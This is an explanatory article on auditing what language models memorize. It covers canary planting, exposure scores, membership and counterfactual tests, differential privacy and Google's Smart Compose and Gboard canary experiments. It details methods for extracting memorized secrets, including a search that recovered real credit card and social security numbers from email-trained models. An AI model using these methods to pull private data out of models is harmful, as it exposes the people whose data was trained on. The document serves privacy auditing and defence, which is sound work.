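# Canaries, exposure and membership tests: auditing what a language model memorized

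## What it means for a model to memorize, and what an audit asks

Memorization is a language model's retention of particular pieces of its training text, as distinct from the general patterns that those pieces share with other text. A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer adjusts its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until the predictions fit a large collection of documents. Some of those documents may contain information that the finished model should not reveal, such as a customer's card number or an unpublished method. Nobody can look up such an item in the parameters, so auditors feed text to the model and measure its response.

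Auditors have two main ways of testing what a model memorized. One is to plant canaries in the training data, which are synthetic records that each contain a randomly chosen secret. Auditors then compute an exposure score, which measures how strongly the trained model favours that secret over the other values that could have been chosen. The other is membership inference, in which auditors take a real document and try to determine from the model's behaviour whether it was in the training data. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced exposure for data such as private messages and identification numbers. A technique is harder to look for than a number, because people can word it in many ways and can apply it without stating it.

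### Probabilities, loss and log-perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short units such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats. To score an existing text, an auditor runs the model on it and records the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text.

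Log-perplexity expresses the same quantity as bits of surprise. Carlini and colleagues define it as a sum over the tokens of the text:

log-perplexity(x₁ … xₙ) = Σᵢ −log₂ Pr(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives "rate" a probability of 1/2 after "the learning", and "decays" a probability of 1/8 after "the learning rate". The first token contributes 1 bit and the second contributes 3, so the two-token continuation has a log-perplexity of 4 bits, equivalent to a probability of 1/16. A token the model was certain of would add 0 bits.

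Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes a different use of the word in OpenAI's recent charts, which average natural logarithms over the tokens. On that scale the same continuation scores about 1.39. The summed version in bits suits an audit better, since a secret has a definite length and the auditor wants to know how much of it the model has memorized.

The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and for language models it is usually the averaged log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers it. Learning grammar and storing a phone number both lower the loss, and the procedure doesn't distinguish between them.

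Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a very large, mixed corpus. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a one-billion-parameter Google model, describes a mixture of 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles. In fine-tuning, the developer further adjusts the same parameters with a much smaller set of texts chosen for some purpose. Developers often split each example into an input and a target response. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the loss then counts only the target tokens, although the input still influences how the model predicts them and how its parameters change.

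### A hypothetical laboratory

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a pretrained model on its internal notes and code to make a research model that works the way the laboratory does. One of the laboratory's training techniques is secret, so before fine-tuning, the staff try to remove all forty documents that describe it. Their search could miss a renamed copy, a meeting note that paraphrases the key step, or a code file that implements the technique without describing it. Once the research model is running, the laboratory wants to know what it learned from the fine-tuning data.

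Several developers have published memorization tests of their models. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite the PaLM 2 report, which measured recovery of injected canaries, and the Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 reports, which measured recovery of sampled training passages. Those models are for general use, whereas the hypothetical laboratory is worried only about one idea that runs through a few dozen documents.

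### Memorizing and generalizing

Low log-perplexity on one of the 40 documents is, by itself, weak evidence that the research model memorized it, because a model that has merely learned the language also gives natural text low scores. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, any decent English model will assign a lower log-perplexity to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if it trained on the second phrase and never saw the first.

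The same holds for a laboratory's internal text, and models are getting better at predicting it. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on a fixed set of its own code, which it held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimated from these figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the recent rate, the total log loss on a typical 500-token stretch of that code drops by roughly 110 bits each year, without any exposure to the code. An auditor who saw a drop of that size between two models and attributed it to a leaked file could easily be wrong.

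Memorization therefore has to mean more than good prediction. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use the example of a training record that contains a request for 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer. A model that outputs those digits may have stored them, or it may be able to multiply. They propose counting only the information that a trained model has about a text beyond what a good general model of such text already has. In practice, they compare the trained model with a larger one trained on much wider data. If the larger model assigns the continuation "rate decays" 4 bits and the research model assigns it 1 bit, the research model holds 3 bits of what they call unintended memorization. For 2¹⁰⁰, the difference would be near zero if both models can do the arithmetic.

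The answer depends on the comparison model, and a suitable one is hard to find for the hypothetical laboratory. A general model has not been trained on the laboratory's abbreviations and notation. The research model will have learned these from thousands of harmless notes, and the subtraction would count that learning as memorization of whichever document the auditor tested.

A model's small size is no assurance that it memorized little. Morris and colleagues trained models on random bits, which have no patterns to generalize from, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for a model with a billion parameters, the model can store 3.6 billion bits. Forty documents of 10,000 bits each would take up about one part in nine thousand of that capacity.

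A model can memorize text before it has been trained for too long. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a made-up social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news, and trained a small model of about 600,000 parameters on it. They stopped training when the model's predictions on new text were best. The model completed the number when given the sentence's opening words and the first few digits.

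### Kinds of memorization

That experiment shows verbatim memorization, meaning that the model can reproduce a stretch of its training text exactly. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports a definition under which memorization is extractable if someone without access to the training data could construct a prompt that makes the model output a training text. Counterfactual memorization is how much including a text in the training data changes the model's performance on that text.

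An auditor who has the documents can run a more generous test than an outsider could. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted exact matches and approximate ones within an edit distance of 10%. Such a test still needs a baseline, because short passages are often predictable even if the model has never seen them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran a similar test on Wikipedia with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training corpus is public. The model reproduced 10-token endings from articles it had never seen about a quarter as often as endings from articles in its training data.

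Cooper and colleagues also found memorization of passages that no realistic amount of sampling would produce. With Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, or about 90 bits of surprise, could be too high to attribute to ordinary predictability. Such a probability is evidence that the model trained on the passage. Cooper and colleagues would therefore reserve the word "extractable" for passages that pass the comparison with unseen text and that the model is also almost certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts.

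Counterfactual memorization comes closest to what the laboratory cares about, because it concerns cause. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

mem(x) = E[M(model trained with x, x)] − E[M(model trained without x, x)]

where M is a measure of performance on x (they use the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly) and E averages over many training runs on random subsets of the data. They trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents. An old news notice in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models which had trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right. A formulaic notice about stock options scored 0.04. The corpus held many near-copies of that notice, so leaving out one of them hardly mattered.

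The notice's low score points to a problem for the laboratory. If the 40 documents repeat one another, removing any one may change almost nothing, because the model can still learn the technique from the other 39. Each document could then have a counterfactual memorization near zero even if the model had learned the technique thoroughly. It would be more useful to compare a model trained on all 40 documents with one trained on none of them.

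A model can also retain a document's content without its wording. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this factual memorization and notes that models very often learn facts without memorizing any text verbatim from the documents that contain them. This is probably the kind of memorization that matters most for a secret technique, and tests that look for strings are poorly suited to detecting it.

### Differential privacy

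Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other end. The developer changes the training procedure so that no single piece of data can have much effect on the result, and proves a bound on the effect. In the standard definition, as Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give it, a randomized training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

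Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighbouring datasets differ by one protected unit, which we can take to be one record for now. S might be the set of all models that complete a certain sentence correctly. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which the record can raise the probability of such an outcome, and δ (delta) allows a small additional increase. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues trained VaultGemma with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When ε is 2, the factor is at most e², or about 7.4, so an outcome with a 1% chance without the record has at most about a 7.4% chance with it.

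The usual method limits how far each record can move the parameters at each step and then adds random noise. Models trained this way lose some capability. VaultGemma, for example, scored 11 on a trivia benchmark, while its non-private counterpart scored 40. The 50-token test detected no memorization in VaultGemma, though it did in every earlier Gemma model trained without the method.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the unit it protects. If the unit is a record, the bound compares training with and without one piece of text. If it is a user, the bound compares training with and without everything that person contributed, which is a much stronger guarantee. Chua and colleagues worked with the Enron emails, a public collection of a company's correspondence, where the median sender contributed 2 messages to the training set and the most prolific contributed 5,049. Protecting single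 records gives the most prolific sender a far weaker guarantee than the median sender.

VaultGemma's unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. In *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. Forty documents about one technique fall into the second category. The laboratory would need to protect all forty as one unit. A record-level bound does extend to groups of records, but it weakens as the group grows.

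Even a strong bound on the fine-tuning data would not cover the pretraining data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already memorized, and that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. If a published paper had described the same technique, the model might have learned it in pretraining, before the laboratory added any notes.

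### Four questions for the auditor

"Did the secret get in?" is thus too loose a question to test. An auditor of the hypothetical research model could be asking any of the following:

1. Was a given document in the training data?
2. Can someone recover its text from the model?
3. Does the model know the technique?
4. Did the model learn the technique from this data?

Answering one of these questions settles the others less often than one might expect. If an auditor recovers a long passage from the model, and the same method does not recover matched passages from outside the training data, then the passage or a near-copy of it was in the training data. But Cooper and colleagues state that failure to extract a text is not evidence of its absence from training, since models do not memorize everything they train on and no single procedure extracts everything they have memorized.

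Suppose next that the auditor could somehow establish that none of the 40 documents was in the data. The meeting note or the code file might still have described the technique in words that match none of the 40. To find out whether the model can use the technique, the auditor has to give it problems on which the technique would help and examine its answers. Good answers would not show where the technique came from. The model may have learned it from the pretraining data, or worked it out from general knowledge, much as it might work out 2¹⁰⁰.

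Showing that the knowledge came from this data requires the counterfactual comparison, which means fine-tuning the model again without any trace of the technique and seeing whether the ability disappears. Zhang and colleagues could do hundreds of runs because their models had only about 112 million parameters, but the laboratory might manage one or two. It would also need a version of its notes and code that it knew to be free of the technique, and it would have used such a version the first time if it had one.

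## Planting canaries and computing exposure

To plant a canary, an auditor draws a secret at random from a large set of candidates and adds it to the training data. Every candidate was equally likely to be drawn, so the auditor can use the model's scores for the others to estimate how it would have scored the secret without training on it. This takes only one training run. The laboratory can't make such an estimate for its 40 documents, because nobody drew the technique at random.

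### The procedure

The method Carlini and colleagues published at USENIX Security in 2019 begins with a format, a fixed text with gaps in it. Their standard example is "The random number is" followed by gaps for nine digits. The candidate set R holds every way of filling the gaps, so here |R| = 10⁹. An auditor measuring the worst case should use secrets quite unlike the rest of the training data, since a model's general knowledge won't help it predict them. Secrets that resemble ordinary text give a result closer to the average case.

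The auditor then fills the gaps with a random number generator, because a person might choose a number like 123456789, which a model could favour without having trained on the canary.

The auditor can then plant many canaries in one dataset, some once and others tens, hundreds or thousands of times, to see how retention grows with dose, the number of times a canary appears in training. The dose equals the number of copies in the data only if training passes over the data once. Training a small model often takes many passes, called epochs, and a canary with one copy in the data has a dose of 10 after ten epochs.

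The training run has to match the one the developer will use for the real model, including the architecture, the number of steps and all other settings. Settings that barely affect a model's quality can change how much it memorizes. In one experiment by Carlini and colleagues, small models that processed 16 examples at a time reached an average exposure of 9.0, while models of the same size that processed 128 at a time reached 32.5, even though their test losses were similar.

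After training, the auditor computes the log-perplexity of the canary and each of the other candidates, then ranks the canary among them. Rank 1 means the model assigns the canary a higher probability than any other candidate. The auditor converts each rank into an exposure score and plots the scores against the number of insertions.

Exposure also depends on the text that the auditor supplies during scoring. Carlini and colleagues scored the same number in the same models with and without the characters that had surrounded it in training. After ten epochs, exposure was 6.1 without those characters and 7.5 with them on both sides. The exact format otherwise made little difference in their tests, but canary design had large effects in later experiments on current models.

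### From guesses to bits

The exposure formula comes from a guessing game. Suppose someone wants to find the planted number and can check each guess. Without the model, they can only try values in an arbitrary order, and on average they will get through about half of the candidate set, or |R|/2 guesses. With the model, they can sort the candidates by log-perplexity and start from the lowest. They then reach the secret after a number of guesses equal to its rank. Access to the model therefore reduces the work by a factor of

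(|R| / 2) / rank

and the base-2 logarithm of that factor is

log₂ |R| − log₂ rank − 1

Carlini and colleagues drop the constant to keep later calculations simple, which leaves

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

A score of 1 therefore means that the model saves the guesser nothing. With a billion candidates, log₂ |R| is about 29.9, and the possible scores run as follows:

| Rank of the canary | Share of candidates ranked at or above it | Exposure in bits |
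|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a billion | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | one in a million | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a thousand | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | half | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | all | 0 |

The middle column gives another way to read the formula. Exposure is the negative logarithm of the share of candidates that are at least as likely as the canary under the model. A value that was not in the training data is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of scoring k bits or more is 1 in 2ᵏ. In *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, Jagielski (2023) calculates that canaries the model has not memorized have a median exposure of about 1, and that a quarter of them score above 2. Their mean is about 1.44 because a few high scores pull it up, so Jagielski prefers the median. Planting more canaries also makes it more likely that some will score high by chance. Among 100 that the model has not memorized,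 about one would score above 6.6 bits.

Carlini and colleagues tried the nine-digit format on the Penn Treebank, the small collection of financial news also used in their social security number experiment. The model was again a small recurrent network, an older design that reads text one piece at a time (here one character) and carries forward an internal state. The randomly chosen number was 281265017. After training, they computed the log-perplexity of all one billion candidates, and the planted number had the lowest, at 14.63 bits. The runner-up, 281265117, differed by one digit and had 18.56 bits. The gap of 3.93 bits makes the planted number about 15 times as likely as the runner-up. The other leading candidates were also slight variations on the planted number.

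### Estimating exposure without ranking every candidate

In *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) report that ranking a billion candidates took a few hours for a model of that size. They estimate that ranking all 10¹⁶ possible values of a 16-digit card number would take 4,100 years on one graphics processor, so they propose two ways to estimate exposure from a small part of the candidate set.

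One way to estimate exposure is to draw some candidates at random as decoys, find the share to which the model assigns at least as high a probability as the canary, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. This works well for weakly memorized canaries. If the true exposure is 3, about one decoy in eight will score at least as high as the canary, so a few hundred decoys give a good estimate.

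Sampling cannot measure very high exposures. Suppose an auditor scores 1,000 decoys drawn from a billion candidates and none of them beats the canary. The canary might rank first in the whole set, but it might also have a million candidates ahead of it, because a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 37% of the time. In general, an auditor who samples m candidates cannot distinguish a canary that ranks first from one that is merely in the top 1/m, and so cannot establish an exposure above log₂ m. For 1,000 decoys that limit is about 10 bits, and an auditor who wants 95% confidence can claim only about 8.4.

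Audits often reach this ceiling, and a score there gives only a lower bound on how strongly the model retained the canary. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used 256 decoys, which allow at most 8 bits. Schwarzschild and colleagues could rank a four-digit code against all 10,000 possibilities, for a true maximum of 13.3 bits. For models that process images as well as text, they drew codes from a set of 2⁴³ and ranked each one among 20,000 candidates. A canary that ranked first scored 14.3 bits out of a possible 43, and they note that this establishes first place only within the sample. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) applied the method to image generators, with random noise images as canaries. Some reached the 10-bit maximum after two insertions.

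In the other method, the auditor computes the log-perplexity of a sample of decoys, fits a smooth distribution to the results, and calculates how much of the area under the curve lies at or below the canary's log-perplexity. The negative logarithm of that area is the estimated exposure. Carlini and colleagues used a skew-normal distribution, which is a bell curve with an extra parameter that lets it lean to one side.

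In a normal distribution, about one part in a billion of the area lies more than six standard deviations below the mean. A canary at that point would have an estimated exposure of 29.9 bits, the same as ranking first among a billion candidates. At seven standard deviations the estimate rises to about 39.5 bits, although the true exposure of a canary from a set of a billion cannot exceed 29.9. Carlini and colleagues consider this useful because an estimate far above the maximum distinguishes a canary well ahead of all its rivals from one barely ahead.

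An exposure estimate from the fitted curve can exceed log₂ m only by extrapolation, because the auditor has no decoys as extreme as the canary to check the curve against. Carlini and colleagues tested the fit on a million samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found no significant difference. This is good evidence that the curve fits the bulk of the distribution, but the test could not have detected an error in the extreme tail, because with a million samples it only detects gaps of roughly a tenth of a percentage point or more. If the true share of candidates beyond the canary were one in a million and the curve put it at one in a billion, the exposure estimate would be about 10 bits too high and the fit would still pass the test.

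Marek and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly with their 256 decoys, and chose sampling because it required less computation. Sampling is also enough for an auditor who only needs to know whether a canary left a trace. Determining whether someone could recover the canary from a large candidate set requires using the curve or trying to recover the canary.

### Searching for the secret

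Carlini and colleagues devised a search that can find the most likely candidate without scoring them all. It uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to unfinished strings as well as finished ones. The possible secrets form a tree, with the empty string at the root and a branch for each character that could come next. Each branch is weighted by that character's surprise in bits. The weights from the root to a finished string add up to the string's log-perplexity, so the path with the lowest total weight leads to the most likely secret. The search is a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding such paths.

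Suppose a secret has two digits, each 0 or 2, and the model gives 0 a probability of 0.6 as the first digit and 2 a probability of 0.4. Their negative log probabilities are 0.74 and 1.32 bits. The search always extends the string with the lowest total, so it starts with 0. If both continuations have a probability of 0.5, then 00 and 02 each total 1.74 bits. The single digit 2 now has the lowest total, at 1.32 bits, so the search extends it next. If the model gives 0 a probability of 0.9 after 2, then 20 totals 1.47 bits and 22 totals 4.64. The search next picks 20, which is complete, and stops, because every other string already has a higher total and adding digits can never reduce a total. Choosing the likeliest digit at each step would have started with 0 and missed 20.

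To use a graphics processor efficiently, Carlini and colleagues extended many strings at once, which cut the running time by a factor of 50 to 500. With this change, the first complete string may not be the most likely one, so they continued the search for as many steps as it had already taken and then chose the most likely string found. For the nine-digit canary, the search needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. The search is fastest for strongly memorized secrets. If a model assigned all candidates the same probability, the search might have to extend nearly every unfinished string in the tree.

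Carlini and colleagues checked their exposure estimates by searching for the canary in trained models. They trained the models on the Penn Treebank with a canary drawn from a set of about 2³⁰ values. They varied the number of insertions and the training method, but brought every model to the same final accuracy. The search always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31. True exposure could not exceed 30, so these figures come from the fitted curve. An exact curve would have put the threshold for recovery close to 30, so the extrapolation was off by perhaps one to three bits. That error is small, but the result comes from one dataset and one kind of small model.

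A canary can be at risk even when its exposure is below 31. The search reports only the most likely string, so it misses a canary ranked second or lower. A canary with an exposure of 25 in that set ranks 32nd out of about a billion, so someone who could check guesses, for instance by trying card numbers on a shopping site, would need 32 attempts to find it.

The search also requires more access than most outsiders have. The searcher needs the model's probabilities for any string they choose, and must know the secret's format and the text around it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that many deployed models return only their most likely output. An auditor inside the laboratory would have access to the probabilities.

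### What the early experiments found

The models in these experiments were very small by current standards, and the findings are now mainly of historical interest. But the results showed that a model can retain the details of a text without seeing it many times or training for too long, contrary to what had been assumed.

A model trained on the Penn Treebank with one copy of a nine-digit canary added had fully memorized the canary by the end of training. To track this memorization, Carlini and colleagues trained on a tenth of the data and estimated the canary's exposure after every batch. Exposure jumped each time the model trained on the batch with the canary, then drifted, mostly downward, until the model saw the canary again. It was 3 after one epoch and 8 after three.

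They next looked at overtraining, which begins when a model's predictions on new text start to get worse while its predictions on the training data keep improving. When trained on a twentieth of the data, the model did best on new text at epoch 10. Exposure climbed quickly until that epoch and then stopped rising, so the model had memorized the canary while it was still learning useful things about English. By epoch 40, estimated exposure was slightly lower because the canary's margin over the other candidates had shrunk, though it still ranked first.

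More recent work supports this for larger models. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on strings from artificial grammars. They counted a string as memorized only once the model's loss on it fell below the lowest loss a model could reach without training on that string. Even by this strict standard, the models had often memorized some strings before they reached their best performance on new ones.

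Carlini and colleagues also tried three standard techniques that might have been expected to limit memorization:

- Weight decay penalizes large parameter values during training. It reduced overtraining on the small sample but had no effect on the canary's exposure.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. At rates up to 20%, which left accuracy about the same, it made no statistically significant difference to memorization.
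- Quantization stores each parameter less precisely after training. Cutting the parameters from 32 bits to 8 barely changed the loss, and the search could still extract the canary.

The quantization result is also evidence against the objection that the model memorized the canary only because it had room for all its training data. At 32 bits per parameter, the model took up 2.4 megabytes, more than the 1.7 megabytes of the compressed training data, so in principle it could have stored everything. At 8 bits it took up 0.6 megabytes, too little to store all the data, but the canary's signal remained. Only training with differential privacy removed the signal.

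Quantization matters more today because developers routinely compress large models before deploying them. Sasi (2026), in *Bits and Memories*, took passages that the open Pythia models were known to have memorized and tested whether compressed versions could still complete them word for word. At 8 bits, the one-billion-parameter model kept over 99% of its passages. At 4 bits, it kept 72% and lost about 4% of its general capability. The smallest model kept 39% at 4 bits and the middle one kept 27%, and both lost far more capability. Sasi concludes that larger models retain more of what they memorized when compressed. Three sizes are weak evidence for a trend, especially since the middle one kept the least, but the results do show that compression does not reliably remove a secret.

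Other kinds of model memorized canaries too. Carlini and colleagues trained a translation model on 100,000 pairs of English and Vietnamese sentences, and added a pair containing a random social security number. When the pair was inserted once, the model ranked the number roughly in the top thousandth of candidates. When it was inserted four times, the model memorized the number completely. Convolutional networks, which process text through sliding windows, memorized less than recurrent networks with the same number of parameters. Their exposures were 18 to 24, compared with 35 to 38 for the recurrent networks. The convolutional networks were also somewhat worse at predicting text.

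In the experiment closest to how a developer might use the method, Carlini and colleagues trained many models with different settings on 500 megabytes of Wikipedia text. The text contained five copies of a canary, a sequence of eight words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 267,735. The model with the best predictions had memorized the canary well enough for extraction, while others that predicted almost as well had memorized much less. A developer who ran such a comparison before the main training run could choose settings that reduce leakage with little loss of quality.

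All of these secrets were artificial. To find out whether models memorize real ones, Carlini and colleagues picked out senders in the Enron emails who had put a social security or credit card number in a message, and trained a separate model on each sender's mail. They then measured exposure for ten of these numbers, comparing each with the other numbers of the same form. The scores ranged from 10 to 52, and the search recovered two credit card numbers and one social security number.

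### Reading an exposure score

A model can be unlikely to output a secret that has high exposure, because exposure measures only the secret's rank. The canary 281265017 had the highest possible exposure, but the model gave it a probability of about 1 in 25,000 (14.63 bits). After "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, so software that chose the most likely character at each step got the first digit wrong. Given "The random number is 2812", the same software completed the number correctly. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore report exposure and recovery as separate results.

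An exposure of 3 means that the canary ranks in the top eighth of candidate sequences by likelihood. The canary could be a million times as likely as a typical candidate, or only slightly likelier. Carlini and colleagues sometimes describe the score too loosely, saying that an exposure of 3 means the canary is 2³, or eight, times as likely as another random sequence.

Exposure scores from candidate sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. An exposure of 13.3 means first place among 10,000 four-digit codes, but only about 100,000th place among a billion nine-digit numbers. In the Enron results, the search recovered a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32 but not a card number with an exposure of 36. The maximum exposure for a nine-digit number is 29.9 bits, so the social security number was probably first in its set. For a sixteen-digit number the maximum is 53.2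 bits, so a score of 36 puts the card number in roughly 145,000th place.

Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, ran into this problem with models that predict where people will travel next. They compared each person's route with similar routes taken by other people, and some people had far more of these than others. They therefore reported the rank divided by the size of the comparison set. But this fraction equals 2^(−exposure), so it contains the same information, and its best possible value still depends on the size of the set. It is simpler to publish the size of the candidate set and the number of decoys scored next to every exposure.

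Exposure measures memorization only if a model that was not trained on the secret would assign the same probability to the secret and the other candidates. Random digits meet that condition, but random locations don't, because together they make an absurd journey. A model will assign a higher probability to a person's real commute whether or not it has memorized it. The hypothetical laboratory would have the same problem if it ranked a sentence describing its technique against random sentences, since the real one would come first because it makes sense. A fair comparison would need many false techniques that a competent researcher would find just as believable.

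## Canary tests on deployed email and keyboard models

Google has used canaries to test two products whose models learn from private text: Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence in Gmail, and Gboard, a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. In both tests, the canaries were random words, and the models trained on them alongside real users' text.

### Smart Compose

Carlini and colleagues ran their largest experiment on the Smart Compose model, a recurrent network with millions of parameters, trained on the emails of millions of people. All users shared the same model, so it could in principle have suggested a private phrase from one person's email to someone else.

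Each canary consisted of five or seven words drawn at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Carlini and colleagues treated the first two and last two words as known, so the secret was the one or three words in the middle. They inserted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion word sequences. The canaries did not affect the model's accuracy.

Canaries that made up one sequence in a billion had negligible exposure. Exposure rose with the number of insertions, but reached only about 10 bits at 10,000. Carlini and colleagues attribute the low exposure to the model training on each canary fewer times than a small model does when it makes many passes over its data. That can't be the whole explanation, because 10,000 insertions is far more than the handful that small models needed. The canary's share of the data probably matters too, since 10,000 insertions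 still made up only one sequence in 100,000.

An exposure of 10 bits puts a canary in the top thousandth of its candidates, so the number of guesses needed to reach it depends on the secret's format. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a three-word secret with this exposure would rank about 8 billionth. A one-word secret would rank about 20th, so someone who knew the other four words and could check guesses would find it quickly. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the exposure is far too low for their search to find a canary, which is clearly right for the longer secrets.

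They suggest that developers use such results to limit how often unique sequences occur in training, and add clipping and noise until no exposure is measurable. At most, the test shows that random phrases as rare as the rarest canaries left no measurable trace in this run, which is weaker than their claim that this approach can ensure empirically that the model never risks revealing a private phrase.

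### Federated learning, clipping and noise

Google trains Gboard's models by federated learning, which originally worked as follows:

1. A server sends the current model to a group of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on text typed on that phone, and sends back the resulting change in the parameters, called an update.
3. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the model.

This procedure, federated averaging, keeps the typed text on the phone. The updates still depend on that text, so the finished model can memorize some of it.

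DP-FedAvg, short for differentially private federated averaging, adds two steps. The phone first clips its update Δ to a maximum length S:

clipped Δ = Δ · min(1, S / ‖Δ‖)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes. Clipping shrinks any update longer than S to length S without changing its direction, and leaves other updates unchanged. After averaging the updates, the server adds Gaussian noise to every parameter. Clipping limits how far one phone can move the model in a round, and the noise makes a movement of that size hard to detect.

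### A simulation with 90 canaries

Before testing the real keyboard, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues simulated federated learning on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers (*Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, 2020). They divided the posts among about 392,000 simulated users, with roughly 2,000 words each, and trained a model with Gboard's architecture and 1.3 million parameters.

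The test used 90 canaries of five random words, such as "dns scoring investigate compact auto". Each canary was assigned to between 4 and 103 users and replaced 1%, 10% or all of their examples, so it appeared between 13 and about 24,500 times.

Thakkar and colleagues tested each canary in two ways, both starting from its first word. They ranked the other four words against 2 million random four-word phrases and counted the canary as memorized if it came first. They also checked whether the canary was the top result of a beam search, which builds a phrase word by word and keeps only the few most likely partial phrases at each step. The table shows how many of the 90 canaries passed each test at several batch sizes.

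| Training method | Data | Ranked first | Found by beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Shuffled | 52–54 | 42–45 |
| Central | Grouped by user | 37–51 | 19–39 |
| Federated averaging | Shuffled | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Federated averaging | Grouped by user | 19–26 | 0–2 |

With ordinary central training (top row), models memorized more than twice as many canaries as with standard federated learning (bottom row), though their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Federated averaging alone, on shuffled data, increased memorization. The large reduction appeared only when each canary stayed with a few users, so the result doesn't carry over to a secret that has spread widely among users.

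Thakkar and colleagues then added clipping and noise to federated averaging, with 5,000 users in each round. On data grouped by user, the number of canaries ranked first fell from 26 to 11 with clipping alone, and to 12 with clipping and noise. Only the version with noise had a differential privacy guarantee (ε = 18.8), but the two counts are too close to show which version had it. On shuffled data, adding noise lowered the count from 58 to 48.

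### The production test on Gboard

In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on real phones. They spent about three weeks training a Spanish next-word model of the same size with DP-FedAvg, using 20,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds. In a live comparison, the model's top prediction was correct 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for the older system based on counts of word sequences.

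To plant canaries without modifying anyone's phone, the researchers created 189 synthetic devices that joined the training alongside real ones. Each synthetic device held 200 sentences, of which 1, 14 or all 200 were copies of one canary and the rest came from a public corpus. Each canary was on 1, 4 or 16 devices, and there were three canaries for each combination of copies and devices, or 27 in total. A typical canary was "extranjera conciertos mercadeo cucharadas segundos", five words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary of 10,000.

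The auditors gave the model the canary's first two words and ranked the remaining three against 2 million random three-word phrases. They also ran a beam search from the same two words and checked whether the canary was among the top five results.

| Devices | Copies per device | Expected dose | Approximate ranks out of 2 million | Found by beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,150 | 637,000; 1,550,000; 1,600,000 | 0 of 3 |
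| 1 | 14 | 16,100 | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 200 | 230,000 | 270,000; 347,000; 894,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,600 | 281,000; 308,000; 1,370,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 64,400 | 1; 16; 762 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 200 | 920,000 | 263; 904; 4,900 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 18,400 | 3,700; 112,000; 129,000 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 257,600 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |
| 16 | 200 | 3,680,000 | 1; 1; 1 | 3 of 3 |

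The doses are so high because each synthetic device took part in about 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds. Real phones join only when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, and the server makes them wait before joining again. The synthetic devices were always available and skipped the wait, so they took part 10 to 100 times as often as any real phone.

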